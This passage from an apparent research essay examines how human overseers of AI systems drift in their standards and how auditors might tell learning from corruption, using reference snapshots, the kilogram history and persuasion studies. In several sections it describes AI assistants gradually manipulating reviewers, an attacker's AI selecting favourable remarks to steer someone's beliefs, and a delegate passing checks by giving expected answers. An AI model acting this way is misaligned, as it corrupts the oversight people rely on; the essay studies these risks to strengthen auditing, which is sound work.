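The error is also large compared with the drift an auditor would look for. Park and colleagues' best simulation disagreed with the person on 27% of survey answers, while in the earlier example of forty overseers only 3% of usual verdicts had changed. Averaging over a large panel cancels errors in different directions, but not errors that all the snapshots share. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of 164 outcomes.

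*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines how such errors can grow when a developer trains a chatbot against a fixed model of people's preferences. As training changes the chatbot, its answers look less like the ones the preference model learned from, and the model's scores become unreliable. This can happen even if the people who made the original choices haven't changed their minds. The paper's remedy is to retrain the preference model occasionally, giving more weight to old examples that resemble the chatbot's current answers. An auditor could weight the reviewer's old grades in the same way, but only if some of last year's reports resemble this year's output.

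A laboratory can at least estimate a snapshot's error on unfamiliar material. It could build a trial version without any of the toxicology reports, then have it grade toxicology reports that the reviewer graded the same month. No time has passed, so any disagreement beyond her noise floor is the snapshot's error. If the snapshot is usually off by 8 points on an unfamiliar topic, then a 9-point difference on risk calculators is weak evidence of drift.

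### Predicting how views would have moved anyway

Even a perfect snapshot would be a limited reference, because the reviewer would have changed somewhat over a year without any AI, and a frozen model doesn't change. The fairer comparison is with the views she would have reached by now on her own.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict, before a recommender is switched on, how far it would shift its users' preferences over time. A recommender that chooses what people see online to maximize long-run clicks can get more of them by changing its users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

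Their method trains a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model learns to infer each person's changing preferences from these choices, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to clicks. To simulate how preferences would change under a new recommender, the model predicts what the person would choose from the new recommender's list, adds that choice to the person's history, updates the preferences, and repeats.

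Ideally, their baseline would have been how preferences develop in an "omniscient" user, who could take in everything available and choose freely. No such users exist, so they used a recommender that picks items at random. They call the changes people undergo with it *natural preference shifts*.

The penalty depends on how much people would have liked the chosen items if their preferences had developed naturally. Suppose a user starts with an interest of 0.8 in sport and 0.2 in politics and would have kept those preferences if shown random items, but the recommender has reversed them. An article purely about politics now scores 0.8 with this user, but would have scored 0.2 under their natural preferences. The gap of 0.6 counts as a sign of unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues train the recommender to maximise the sum of three scores for the items people choose, based on their current,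 initial and natural preferences. Changing someone's tastes raises the first score but usually lowers the other two.

They tested this only on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences. The users followed a model from economics in which people partly adopt tastes that are convenient, and the researchers built in some tastes that were especially profitable to encourage. The table compares a recommender trained for long-run engagement alone with one trained on all three scores. It also shows the learned model's estimates for each, made from past choices alone.

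| Recommender | Scores from | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | True simulated users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Engagement only | Learned model | 5.58 | 1.28 | 2.05 |
| With penalty | True simulated users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| With penalty | Learned model | 5.42 | 5.57 | 3.88 |

The penalty reduced engagement somewhat and kept users much closer to the preferences they would have developed by themselves. The learned model also ranked the two recommenders correctly, which is what Carroll and colleagues needed, but it was much worse at measuring the size of the influence. For the engagement-only recommender, the true gap between current and natural preferences was 7.49 − (−1.09), or about 8.6, while the learned model estimated about 3.5. An auditor with a model like this could probably tell which of two assistants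 influences reviewers more, but might miss more than half of the influence.

The method also depends on where the records come from. Carroll and colleagues hope for data from many varied recommenders, but recognise that testing harmful ones on real people is costly and risky. A responsible company will therefore have records mostly from systems it thought safe, and must extrapolate from them to the manipulative systems it is worried about. A laboratory would have the same problem with its assistants.

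The random recommender has no obvious equivalent in oversight work. The assistant could show the reviewer a random selection of its remarks instead of those it ranks highest. That would remove its influence over what she notices, but she would still be reading AI remarks all day. Another option is to simulate a year of ordinary life without AI. However, *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that simulated people adopt the opinions of those around them more readily than real people do. A twin that spent a simulated year among colleagues would therefore probably change more than the reviewer would have.

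Carroll and colleagues treat natural shifts as a region in which things are unlikely to go badly wrong, without claiming that these are the only good shifts. They accept that the penalty will discourage some harmless or useful changes.

### Idealised humans

The omniscient user resembles Wei Dai's idealised humans, who meet new experiences only when they are ready for them. Unlike a frozen snapshot, these humans can keep learning, and nothing rushes or manipulates them.

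Rohin Shah objected that people with a stake in a situation may judge it better. A nurse who has sat with dying patients probably knows things about when to stop treatment that a thoughtful person in a quiet room does not. On this view, some of what looks like corruption is knowledge the idealised human lacks.

The reply is that the idealised human can choose those experiences. If sitting with the dying would improve their judgment, they can go and do it once they feel prepared, then come back and think it over. This answers Shah well where a visit is enough. It works less well where the stakes themselves do the teaching, because someone who can go home at any time is not in the nurse's position. The idealised human also has to know which experiences are worth having, and may not feel ready for the ones that would change their mind. (Whether the person who comes back should have authority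 over the one who left is a question for later.)

A laboratory would have to simulate an idealised human, starting from a model of a real reviewer. The model would have to predict which experiences she would choose in a life she has never lived and how each would change her, but current digital twins barely react to being told what year it is.

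## Drift that moves every reference point together

*Shared drift* moves overseers and every reference point together, so comparing them does not reveal it. An auditor who subtracts the reference group's change from the overseers' change removes any movement that was equal in both groups, however large, including any part that AI caused, for example by contaminating the reference group. Old records and frozen models do not change, but a laboratory loses that advantage if it keeps replacing them with newer ones.

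### The kilogram and its copies

People who look after standard weights have had this problem for more than a century. From 1889 the kilogram was the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps near Paris. *Kilogram*, a history from the American standards institute NIST, explains that by definition the cylinder's mass could not change. On rare occasions, staff compared it with its official copies. Over about 100 years, most copies gained mass relative to the cylinder, by around 50 micrograms on average. Weighing them against each other could not show whether the copies had grown heavier, the cylinder had grown lighter, or both.

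Those cylinders drifted apart, so everyone knew that something had changed. Between 1992 and 2014, the bureau left the prototype in its safe and calibrated other countries' weights against a set of working standards, which staff regularly compared with one another. According to Stock (2015), in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*, the bureau noticed the working standards drifting relative to each other but missed the drift they had in common. In 2013 it estimated the uncertainty of its mass unit at 7 micrograms. When staff weighed the working standards against the prototype again in 2014, all of them had lost between 18 and 88 micrograms, and the bureau's reported masses were 35 micrograms too high. The standards it used most had lost the most, possibly through wear. The committee that supervises the bureau recorded that the bureau would update eleven years of calibration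 certificates (CIPM, 2015).

The differences in mass between the prototype and its six official copies had changed much less, by only 1 microgram on average since 1992. This is limited evidence of stability, because all seven are made of the same alloy, sat in the same safe and went through the same cleaning. Stock also had a more independent comparison, a cylinder that the French Academy of Sciences had kept unused in Paris for 22 years. It too had changed by only 1 microgram relative to the prototype. Storage conditions are therefore an unlikely cause of drift, although all eight cylinders could still have changed together.

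On 20 May 2019 a new definition of the kilogram ended its dependence on a particular object. The definition fixes the numerical value of the Planck constant, a quantity from quantum physics, and laboratories work out masses from that. One method, the Kibble balance, compares an object's weight with a known electromagnetic force. Another adds up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. BIPM's *Frequently Asked Questions about the revision of the SI* (2019) explains that the definition was changed because nobody could be sure that the old prototype was not changing relative to a true invariant. Experiments can now show whether the prototype's mass changes.

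The new methods don't agree perfectly. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) reports a comparison among ten institutes, after which laboratories had to lower mass values based on the old prototype by 12 micrograms, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms. Laboratories also can't use the constant to determine whether the prototype's mass drifted in its first century, because nobody could compare the two precisely enough at the time.

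### Each generation's idea of normal

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a human version of this in 1995 and called it *shifting baseline syndrome*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. If stocks shrink during every career, each generation starts from a lower level, and nobody sees the whole decline.

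People can easily tell this story about almost anything, so Sarah Papworth and colleagues set conditions in 2009 for showing that it has happened. The environment must have changed, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with the biological records. If younger or less experienced people have a different picture of the past from older ones, the cause may be *generational amnesia*, in which knowledge dies out because nobody passes it on. People who lived through a change but think things were always as they are now have *personal amnesia*. The researchers looked for both in villagers' knowledge of birds. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* adds that time can distort both individual and collective memories, so nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring. The researchers needed bird counts to tell whether younger villagers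 were unaware of a real change or older ones remembered the past as better than it was.

Later tests disagree about how much the syndrome matters. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) used a large online questionnaire about ten British bird species and found evidence of generational amnesia. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), older participants judged the decline in house sparrows and tree pipits more accurately and were more likely to support conserving them. But *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a study of environmental managers, found that experience had no significant effect on how abundant they thought the birds were or should be. It concluded that any effect a larger sample revealed would be too small to matter much in practice.

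The managers are probably the better comparison for professional reviewers, and their result is mildly reassuring. But their field has decades of counts to consult, which a laboratory overseeing AI doesn't have. A reviewer hired in 2029 will have learned from that year's systems what an ordinary AI report looks like.

Drift audits that compare each reviewer with her own first snapshot can understate this kind of drift. Suppose standards loosen by 1 point a quarter, each reviewer stays two years, and every recruit arrives with the standards of the day. No reviewer will be more than 8 points from her own first snapshot, but after five years the panel will be 20 points more lenient than the original one. To detect the full shift, the auditor has to compare today's panel with reviewers who have left, and accept the extra noise from comparing different people.

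### When bad outputs become rare

Standards can also shift within an hour if the mix of cases changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end. For some participants, that share then fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who kept seeing equal numbers did not change. The shift occurred even when the researchers told people to be consistent and paid them for it.

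In the one of the seven experiments closest to an overseer's work, 84 Harvard students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Some proposals were ambiguous, such as one that involved giving people a plant as a natural remedy for itching when it would cause itching. A third of the first 96 proposals were unethical. For one group of students, that share then fell in steps to about 4%, and they became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals. The other group, for whom the share stayed at a third, did not.

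The researchers could check the dots against their colour values, which human judgment cannot alter. For the proposals, they had to use the average rating from several hundred online participants, which they called "objective ethicality" for convenience. That average was enough to show that one group of students had changed their judgments and the other had not. But if the raters and the students had all shared some earlier drift, the experiment could not have detected it.

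Later work mostly supports the colour result but complicates the explanation. The conference abstract *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports replicating it in two experiments. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor review findings that the effect appears in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which a purely general mechanism would not predict. They favour no single explanation but describe range-frequency theory as influential. It holds that a judgment depends partly on where a case lies between the extremes someone has seen and partly on how it ranks among recent cases.

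A made-up example shows how this would affect the reviewer. Suppose she gives the two parts equal weight:

badness = ½ × position in the range + ½ × share of recent reports that are less bad.

Suppose an overseer judges a report's badness by averaging its position in the range of recent reports with the share of recent reports that are less bad, and fails any report that scores above 0.6. One report's faults rate 5, where the best recent report rates 0 and the worst rates 10, and half of recent reports are less bad. Its badness is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, so she passes it. A year later the system has improved, and 94% of recent reports are less bad than this one. Its badness is now (0.5 + 0.94)/2 = 0.72, so she fails it. If she occasionally saw a terrible report that rated 20, this report's position in the range would fall to 0.25 and its badness to about 0.595, so she would just pass it again.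 Albrecht and Spektor describe a 2022 study by Levari with a similar result, in which widening the range at the rare end reduced or eliminated the shift.

Feedback also seems to affect the direction of drift. Many studies of visual search have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, the opposite of what happened with the dots. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced much of the difference to whether people are told after each answer if it was right. People tended to miss rare targets when they got this feedback and to see too many when they didn't. Overseers seldom get prompt feedback, so the dot results are probably more relevant to them, but a laboratory can't assume that all its reviewers will become stricter. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a changing mix of cases, and it favoured the more common category. An AI grader retrained on recent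 outputs might therefore become more lenient while human reviewers become stricter, though such a small network is weak evidence about modern language models.

As an AI system improves, then, its overseers may start failing reports they would once have passed, and the failure rate may hardly fall. Understating the system's progress in this way is fairly harmless, but missing a decline is worse. When Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, people became less willing to call a dot blue. If a system slowly became more flattering, its reviewers might likewise stop counting mild flattery as a fault as it became common. The reference group would drift too if it read the same outputs, and new recruits would arrive already used to them.

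The way the laboratory presents an audit set could hide the effect. If it gives the reviewer a hundred old reports in one go, many of them bad, it restores last year's mix for a while, and she may judge them as she did last year. The audit would find no drift, even though her standards in everyday work had moved. This is another reason to mix old reports into ordinary work a few at a time. (Albrecht and Spektor note that it is unclear whether the shift lasts or depends on the cases someone has just seen. If it vanishes with the old mix, it isn't strictly drift, but it still affects which outputs she accepts.)

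### Comparing with the previous quarter or the first

Suppose a panel accepts 60% of the audit cases at the start and becomes 1 point more lenient each quarter. The laboratory audits every quarter and sounds an alarm if the rate has risen by more than 1.7 points. Leaving noise aside, the two possible comparisons give these results:

| Quarter | Acceptance rate | Rise since previous quarter | Rise since first snapshot |
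|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | | |
| 1 | 61% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 62% | 1 | 2, alarm |
| 3 | 63% | 1 | 3, alarm |
| 12 | 72% | 1 | 12, alarm |

Comparing the panel with its first snapshot triggers the alarm in the second quarter, but comparing it with the previous quarter never does, even if the panel ends up accepting everything.

Noise blurs this contrast. With a standard error of 1.02 points, as for the panel of 40 in the earlier examples, the comparison with the previous quarter would trigger an alarm in about 25% of audits, and anyone who investigated would find only a 1-point change. The comparison with the first snapshot would trigger an alarm about 62% of the time in the second quarter, 90% in the third and 99% in the fourth.

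A laboratory may still prefer recent snapshots, because old ones cover kinds of output that the system no longer produces. It could add up the quarterly changes to measure long-term drift, but their errors can add up too, and after 12 quarters the standard error could reach 1.02 × √12, or about 3.5 points. It is better to make both comparisons, using the previous quarter to catch sudden jumps on new kinds of output and the first snapshot to catch slow drift on old ones. If each batch is used for only one comparison with the first snapshot, the panel has to judge several years' worth of batches at the start. At ten short cases a quarter, three years would take 120 cases per overseer.

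### Delegating to a slightly later self

One proposal for using AI to make very large decisions depends on a long series of comparisons between neighbours. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study how to train an AI to report what it knows, for example that a thief has tampered with a security camera so that a stolen diamond still appears on screen. If that worked, a person could ask the AI factual questions about a plan but might still be unable to say whether its distant consequences were good. Those consequences might involve an alien form of life whose moral importance she lacked the concepts to assess.

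Christiano and colleagues suggest that the overseer should judge only what happens to her over the next 24 hours and choose a delegate. By default the delegate is herself a little later, since she trusts people similar to herself, but she can pick someone who seems wiser. Each delegate chooses the next, and after many steps the delegates may understand enough to judge the far future. The AI then acts on their verdict.

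Each person in the chain compares her successor with herself, just as the laboratory compared each quarter with the previous one. Changes too small to worry anyone can add up, so the last person may differ from the first by any amount, even if each person trusts her successor. Suppose each handover has a 99.9% chance of preserving everything the first person would care about on reflection, and nobody later repairs a loss. After ten years of daily handovers, the chance that all of it survives is 0.999^3,650, or about 2.6%.

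That calculation is unfair if later delegates can notice and undo mistakes, which is much of the reason for making them wiser. The first person also doesn't want a delegate who agrees with her about everything, because then delegating would gain her nothing. The obvious check is to show her the last delegate's verdict, but she can't assess a verdict that depends on concepts she doesn't have, which is the difficulty the proposal was meant to avoid.

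She could instead leave simpler questions that she does understand, along with her answers, and ask distant delegates to answer them too. If the thousandth delegate thought it fine to deceive a friend for money, she would have reason to look more closely. This check would miss a change that affected only the unfamiliar questions, and a clever delegate who wanted to keep the power could give the expected answers.

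### References that may move less

BIPM's answer to wear was to stop using all its standards equally. Stock (2021), in *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*, describes a hierarchy introduced in 2015, with three very different levels of use, including a few prototypes for exceptional use only. A laboratory could do the same with its first snapshot, by drawing on some cases every quarter and some once a year, and sealing the rest for five years. This protects the cases from memory and from leaking into the assistant's training data. It can't remove drift that was already there on the day of the snapshot. (Whether that day's judgments deserve authority is a question for later.)

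Recording reasons as well as verdicts helps, but later readers will interpret the words by their own standards. Levari and colleagues give the example of "aggression", which Webster's dictionary defined in 1960 as "an unprovoked attack or invasion" and which can now include making too little eye contact. The wording of a rule against aggressive answers could stay the same for decades while the panel applied it to more and more answers. Reasons that mention particulars, such as "the dose is a thousand times too high", should keep their meaning better than reasons that rely on words like "harmful" or "respectful".

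A laboratory can also look for references whose standards are likely to move for different reasons, such as panels in Seoul, Nairobi and Oslo. It should look at each panel's change from its own first snapshot separately, because subtracting one panel's change from another's would again cancel shared drift. Suppose all three panels become 5 points more lenient although their local news and politics have little in common. A shared cause is then more likely, and AI would be an obvious candidate if they all used similar assistants. The cause could also be something else that spread worldwide, including a good argument.

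References from earlier periods are safer from AI influence. For example, no chatbot influenced the decisions a hospital ethics committee published in 1995. But those decisions don't cover many of the cases that someone overseeing AI faces, and a person living today, who may have been influenced by AI, has to choose which committee to consult and decide how its reasoning applies.

Facts are the most reliable reference where they are available. The laboratory could plant 50 known errors, such as wrong doses and invented citations, in reports each year. If the reviewer found 45 in her first year and 36 in her third, with similar errors and the same help, she has become worse at finding errors, even if everyone else has changed too. This check requires judgment only to confirm that the planted errors are errors. It can't show changes in her opinions, such as whether she has become too tolerant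 of flattery or too willing to let a chatbot help someone read a partner's private messages.

### Why values have no Planck constant

Physicists could give up the prototype because they could measure masses without it, against the Planck constant, which they had strong reasons to think doesn't change. Experiments as different as a Kibble balance and a silicon sphere also gave nearly the same value for the constant, and they are unlikely to share all their errors.

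People disagree about whether any such fixed standard exists for values. Those who believe in one disagree about whether it is reducing suffering, respecting consent or something else. An auditor could pick one of these and measure it as well as possible, but the choice would still depend on the judgment of the auditor or other people alive today, which shared drift may already have changed. If we had moral instruments as independent as the Kibble balance and the silicon sphere, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than agreement among people who have read the same books and talked to the same chatbots.

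A laboratory could still define acceptable behaviour as whatever its panel accepted in January 2027. This would give it a stable target and make drift measurable in principle. But like the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram, the January panel would be correct by definition, and any later disagreement with it would count as drift in whoever disagreed.

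## Telling learning from corruption once a change is found

When an audit finds drift, a laboratory has to decide whether the new judgments are better or worse than the old ones, unless it treats its January panel as correct by definition. The size of the change is little help, since a good argument can change a reviewer's judgments a lot and boredom can change them slightly.

Suppose that last year she failed any report that filled a gap in the data on one chemical with results for a similar one, a practice toxicologists call read-across. It can avoid a lot of animal testing, but it can also give badly wrong results. Hexane and heptane, for example, are closely related solvents, but hexane is much more damaging to nerves. She has since read forty AI reports that used read-across, and she now passes most such reports.

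### Criteria that change during grading

Grading can change people's standards by showing them what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers who build on language models try a tool for writing automatic checks. The model's task was to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade its answers, but had to grade some answers to work out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes *criteria drift*.

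In a study by Shankar and colleagues, five participants wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad answers, which looks like learning. The same five also reinterpreted old criteria to fit what the model was producing. Two of them at first failed any answer that included an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or just got used to the model's mistakes. One participant also twice gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed fine, only to stay consistent with earlier grades, which further complicates an auditor's task. The researchers doubted that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on the answers people had seen.

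Later work has mostly taken criteria drift as given. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool that derives criteria from the outputs instead of asking for them in advance. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts on teaching made their criteria more descriptive while comparing chatbot answers with an AI judge's scores. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports that when one annotator rated some images again after six months, the new ratings agreed only moderately with the old ones. The researchers concluded from the changed ratings that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in the images, as one would expect from learning. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one annotator and the researchers' own reading of the cases.

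The largest study uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and on the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, but in 2024 they still preferred the stronger model about as often as before.

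In Chen and colleagues' model, someone votes "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below a threshold:

max(*q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ) < *r*.

Here *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ are the quality the voter sees in the two answers, and *r* is the quality the voter demands. The share of such votes can rise because *r* has gone up, or because voters look more closely and find flaws they used to miss, which lowers the quality they see. The votes look the same in both cases. Finding real flaws is learning, while a higher *r* could be learning or corruption.

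Keswani and colleagues likewise found it hard to tell why an individual's repeated choices about kidney allocation had changed. The right correction depends on the reason. If people are learning, a developer should give more weight to their latest choices, but if they are answering erratically, doing so would fit the model to noise.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Much of the writing on AI influence tries to distinguish learning from corruption by how an AI changed someone's mind. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits people's biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. It may work outside a person's awareness,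 or stir up feelings that the person notices but that conflict with their considered judgment. Over many conversations, it can also proceed in steps too small to notice.

The forty reports could easily contain both. One report might cite a study that compared read-across predictions with animal tests, which is evidence. Others might call the practice "standard" every time they use it, until she stops asking whether it suits the chemical. El-Sayed and colleagues recognise that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. They add that rational persuasion can do harm when someone lacks an important fact, such as when they give a child a nutritious meal without knowing about an allergy. If the reports described only successful uses of read-across, she could reason well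 from them and still adopt the wrong standard.

Newer definitions differ in what an auditor would have to look for:

- Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, hold that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny, while manipulation deliberately gets around their reasoning.
- Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives its AI a rule of thumb. If the AI would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out, that is a warning sign.
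- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs, and notes that researchers disagree about how to identify manipulation.
- *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a significant shift in opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation. By that measure, the reviewer's change of mind would itself prove the case, even if she had learned something true.

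Her endorsement is weak evidence too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

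Even a reliable test for manipulation would not settle whether her change was corruption, because forty entirely honest reports could still wear her down.

### Asking for reasons

The laboratory can start by asking her why she now accepts read-across. Suppose she cites the study that compared its predictions with animal tests. An outside toxicologist can check whether the study exists, whether she has described it correctly, and whether it covers the reports she is passing. If it covered only skin irritation and she is passing claims about kidneys, she doesn't yet have a good reason.

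Even if she gives a sound reason, it may not be what changed her mind. The dot experiment showed that people can misjudge what has influenced them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, describes the most dangerous manipulation as the kind people don't fully realise is shaping their judgment. Asking them about it would reveal little. She might also repeat a justification that the assistant supplied after she had already changed. The auditor could make the opposite mistake too, because an experienced reviewer can be right without being able to explain why. Notes she made while grading would be better evidence than an explanation she gives the auditor later.

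### Trying the arguments on fresh reviewers

The laboratory can also find out whether her reasons convince people who haven't spent a year with the assistant. It could recruit reviewers who have not seen the forty reports, assign them at random to four groups, and ask each person whether to accept the same use of read-across. These results are invented:

| What the reviewers read first | Share who accept |
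|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| The case for read-across, in the AI's words | 60% |
| The same reasons, as a plain list | 50% |
| The plain list and an equally good case against | 35% |

The AI's version raised acceptance by 30 points and the plain list raised it by 20, so the wording seems to account for about a third of the effect. When reviewers also read the case against, the increase fell to 5 points. She may have changed her mind mainly because nobody had argued the other side.

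Akbulut and colleagues made a similar comparison in nine studies with 10,101 participants. Some people discussed a topic with an AI model instructed to argue for one side, while others read cards with one-sided arguments. The conversations had the largest added effect over the cards in finance, possibly because going back and forth helped people engage with the technical details. The AI's wording may have helped readers of the read-across reports in the same way, so the 10 points that disappeared when that wording was removed might have come from clearer explanation rather than manipulation. A plain list can also lose details that made an argument good.

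Checking the reports for manipulative tactics would not show whether a change was learning or corruption. In the public policy studies, the model used such tactics in 30.3% of its responses when researchers told it to and in 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. Yet across the studies, Akbulut and colleagues often found no significant difference in how much the two versions changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

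A weakness of adding the opposite case is that someone has to judge whether the two cases are equally good. If read-across is right for this chemical, a brilliant argument against it will mislead people. The result shows how much her change depended on hearing one side, but not which side is correct. With one verdict per person, the laboratory would also need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 60%.

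### Breaks, evidence and hours of exposure

If her acceptance falls back after a few weeks on other work, fatigue or the recent mix of cases probably caused the rise. If it stays high, the laboratory learns much less, because habits can last as well as learning. On Chatbot Arena, people did not judge more harshly right after a comparison that included a strong model, which suggests that their standards rose slowly. A short break might not reverse such a change. Learning can also fade, for example if she forgets which kinds of chemical the animal study covered.

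The timing of the change may be more informative. Suppose the animal study first appeared in the twelfth report. If she rejected read-across in the first eleven reports and accepted it in most of the rest, the study probably changed her mind. If she became slightly more accepting with every report, including those that offered no argument, familiarity is a more likely cause.

Chen and colleagues used the number of times someone had already voted as a rough measure of exposure. Within the same month, people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to call both answers bad. But newcomers were also harsher on their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Time spent on the site therefore can't explain the whole rise, though these newcomers may have used other AI systems.

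The effects of exposure time and evidence are hard to separate because people get evidence by reading. Each report could give her another example of read-across working, so a gradual change could come from learning as well as from familiarity. A laboratory could separate the two by giving some new reviewers forty reports that use read-across without defending it, and giving others four reports and the animal study. If the forty reports alone changed reviewers' judgments, familiarity may have changed hers too.

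### Sound and unsound uses

The most useful test is probably to give her new reports on chemicals for which toxicologists already know whether read-across works. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar use of answers with known flaws, to distinguish closer scrutiny from a higher threshold. Suppose that last year she accepted 10% of sound uses and 5% of unsound ones. If she now accepts 80% of the sound uses and 10% of the unsound ones, she has learned when the practice works. If she now accepts 80% of the sound uses and 75% of the unsound ones, she has mostly stopped objecting to it.

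This test needs an answer key, and none exists for practices on which experts disagree or for value judgments such as how much risk to accept in drinking water. Agreement among the overseers is a poor substitute. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an AI model rewrote the parts of a grading guide that had divided a panel of AI judges. The judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with people did not increase.

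### Can a defender recognise manipulation?

Wei Dai argued that manipulation is easier to optimise than to detect. Paul Christiano replied that he expected automated systems to warn people about the likely effects of messages before they read them. Dai asked how such a system would recognise an attacker who tells an AI to talk to Christiano, perhaps for years, in whatever way makes him most likely to adopt some ideology. Each message could look like ordinary conversation about ethics.

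Dai had pointed out that an attacker can measure whether manipulation succeeds. Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing it, which would mean a defender can measure this too. If the attacker's AI writes many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, a defender's AI of equal capability can predict the same effect. It can then warn the reader or give less weight to the opinion the reader forms afterwards.

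Dai's harder case was an argument for a false philosophical claim, whose error neither the reader nor the reader's AI could find. Christiano thought a pattern would still reveal the attacker. Suppose that ordinary remarks lean toward or away from the ideology at random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who picks the most favourable of 20 remarks gets an average lean of about 1.9. One such remark would not stand out, but ten would have a total lean of nearly 19. The total for ten ordinary remarks has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so a defender who knew what ordinary remarks looked like would soon notice.

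However, the defender may not know that. If the ideology were true and well supported, honest remarks might also have an average lean of 1.9. Christiano recognised that the defender sees only the messages the attacker chose, not the alternatives, and so may be unable to tell whether someone is steering the discussion or honest discussion leads there. He thought this would happen only when the right answer depended on information that other people had and the defender and their AI lacked. Amplified oversight fits that description uncomfortably well, because the reviewer needs the assistant for information she lacks.

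A laboratory has one advantage over Christiano's defender in that it can run its own assistant again. It could generate twenty alternative remarks on each of the forty reports and check whether the ones she saw were unusually favourable to read-across. This would expose selection among the assistant's possible remarks, but not a bias that training had put into all of them.

Dai also worried that filters would harm honest people. If a filter flagged anything an uncompromised Dai would be unlikely to say, others would become suspicious whenever Dai had a new idea. Moral progress would then depend on which ideas the filters rated as likely. Drift alarms could affect overseers similarly if the laboratory treated every unexpected change as a fault.

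### Responding to an alarm

The laboratory can pause the use of her grades on read-across reports while it investigates. She can go on grading everything else, so a pause of a few weeks does little harm unless a release depends on those grades. Frequent pauses over false alarms would do more harm, partly because staff would stop taking them seriously.

The company can also have someone else recheck her recent decisions, starting with those where read-across decided between a pass and a fail. A colleague who has not seen the forty reports could do this with help from the outside toxicologist. If the company has already used her grades to train the report-writing system, it might have to repeat the training as well as correct the grades.

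Restoring the earlier criteria means failing read-across again, at least until better evidence arrives. Reviewers can apply such a rule without believing in it, much as the participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues gave grades for the sake of consistency. It also throws away anything they have learned. (Whether earlier criteria deserve this authority is the subject of the next section.)

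If the change seems justified, the laboratory can accept it openly by recording the new criterion, the reasons and the date. It should keep the old snapshot so that later auditors can see how far the standard has moved and that the move was deliberate. Chen and colleagues recommend that evaluation platforms report results by both a fixed standard and a current one, because people's needs may really have changed.

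*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a policy that limits how far and how fast an AI system may shift a person's preferences, without judging each change. The shift is measured against how those preferences would have developed under some baseline, such as a human tutor in education. A laboratory could similarly require extra approval whenever its overseers diverged from the reference group by more than a set amount. This would slow unidentified corruption, but it would slow learning just as much.

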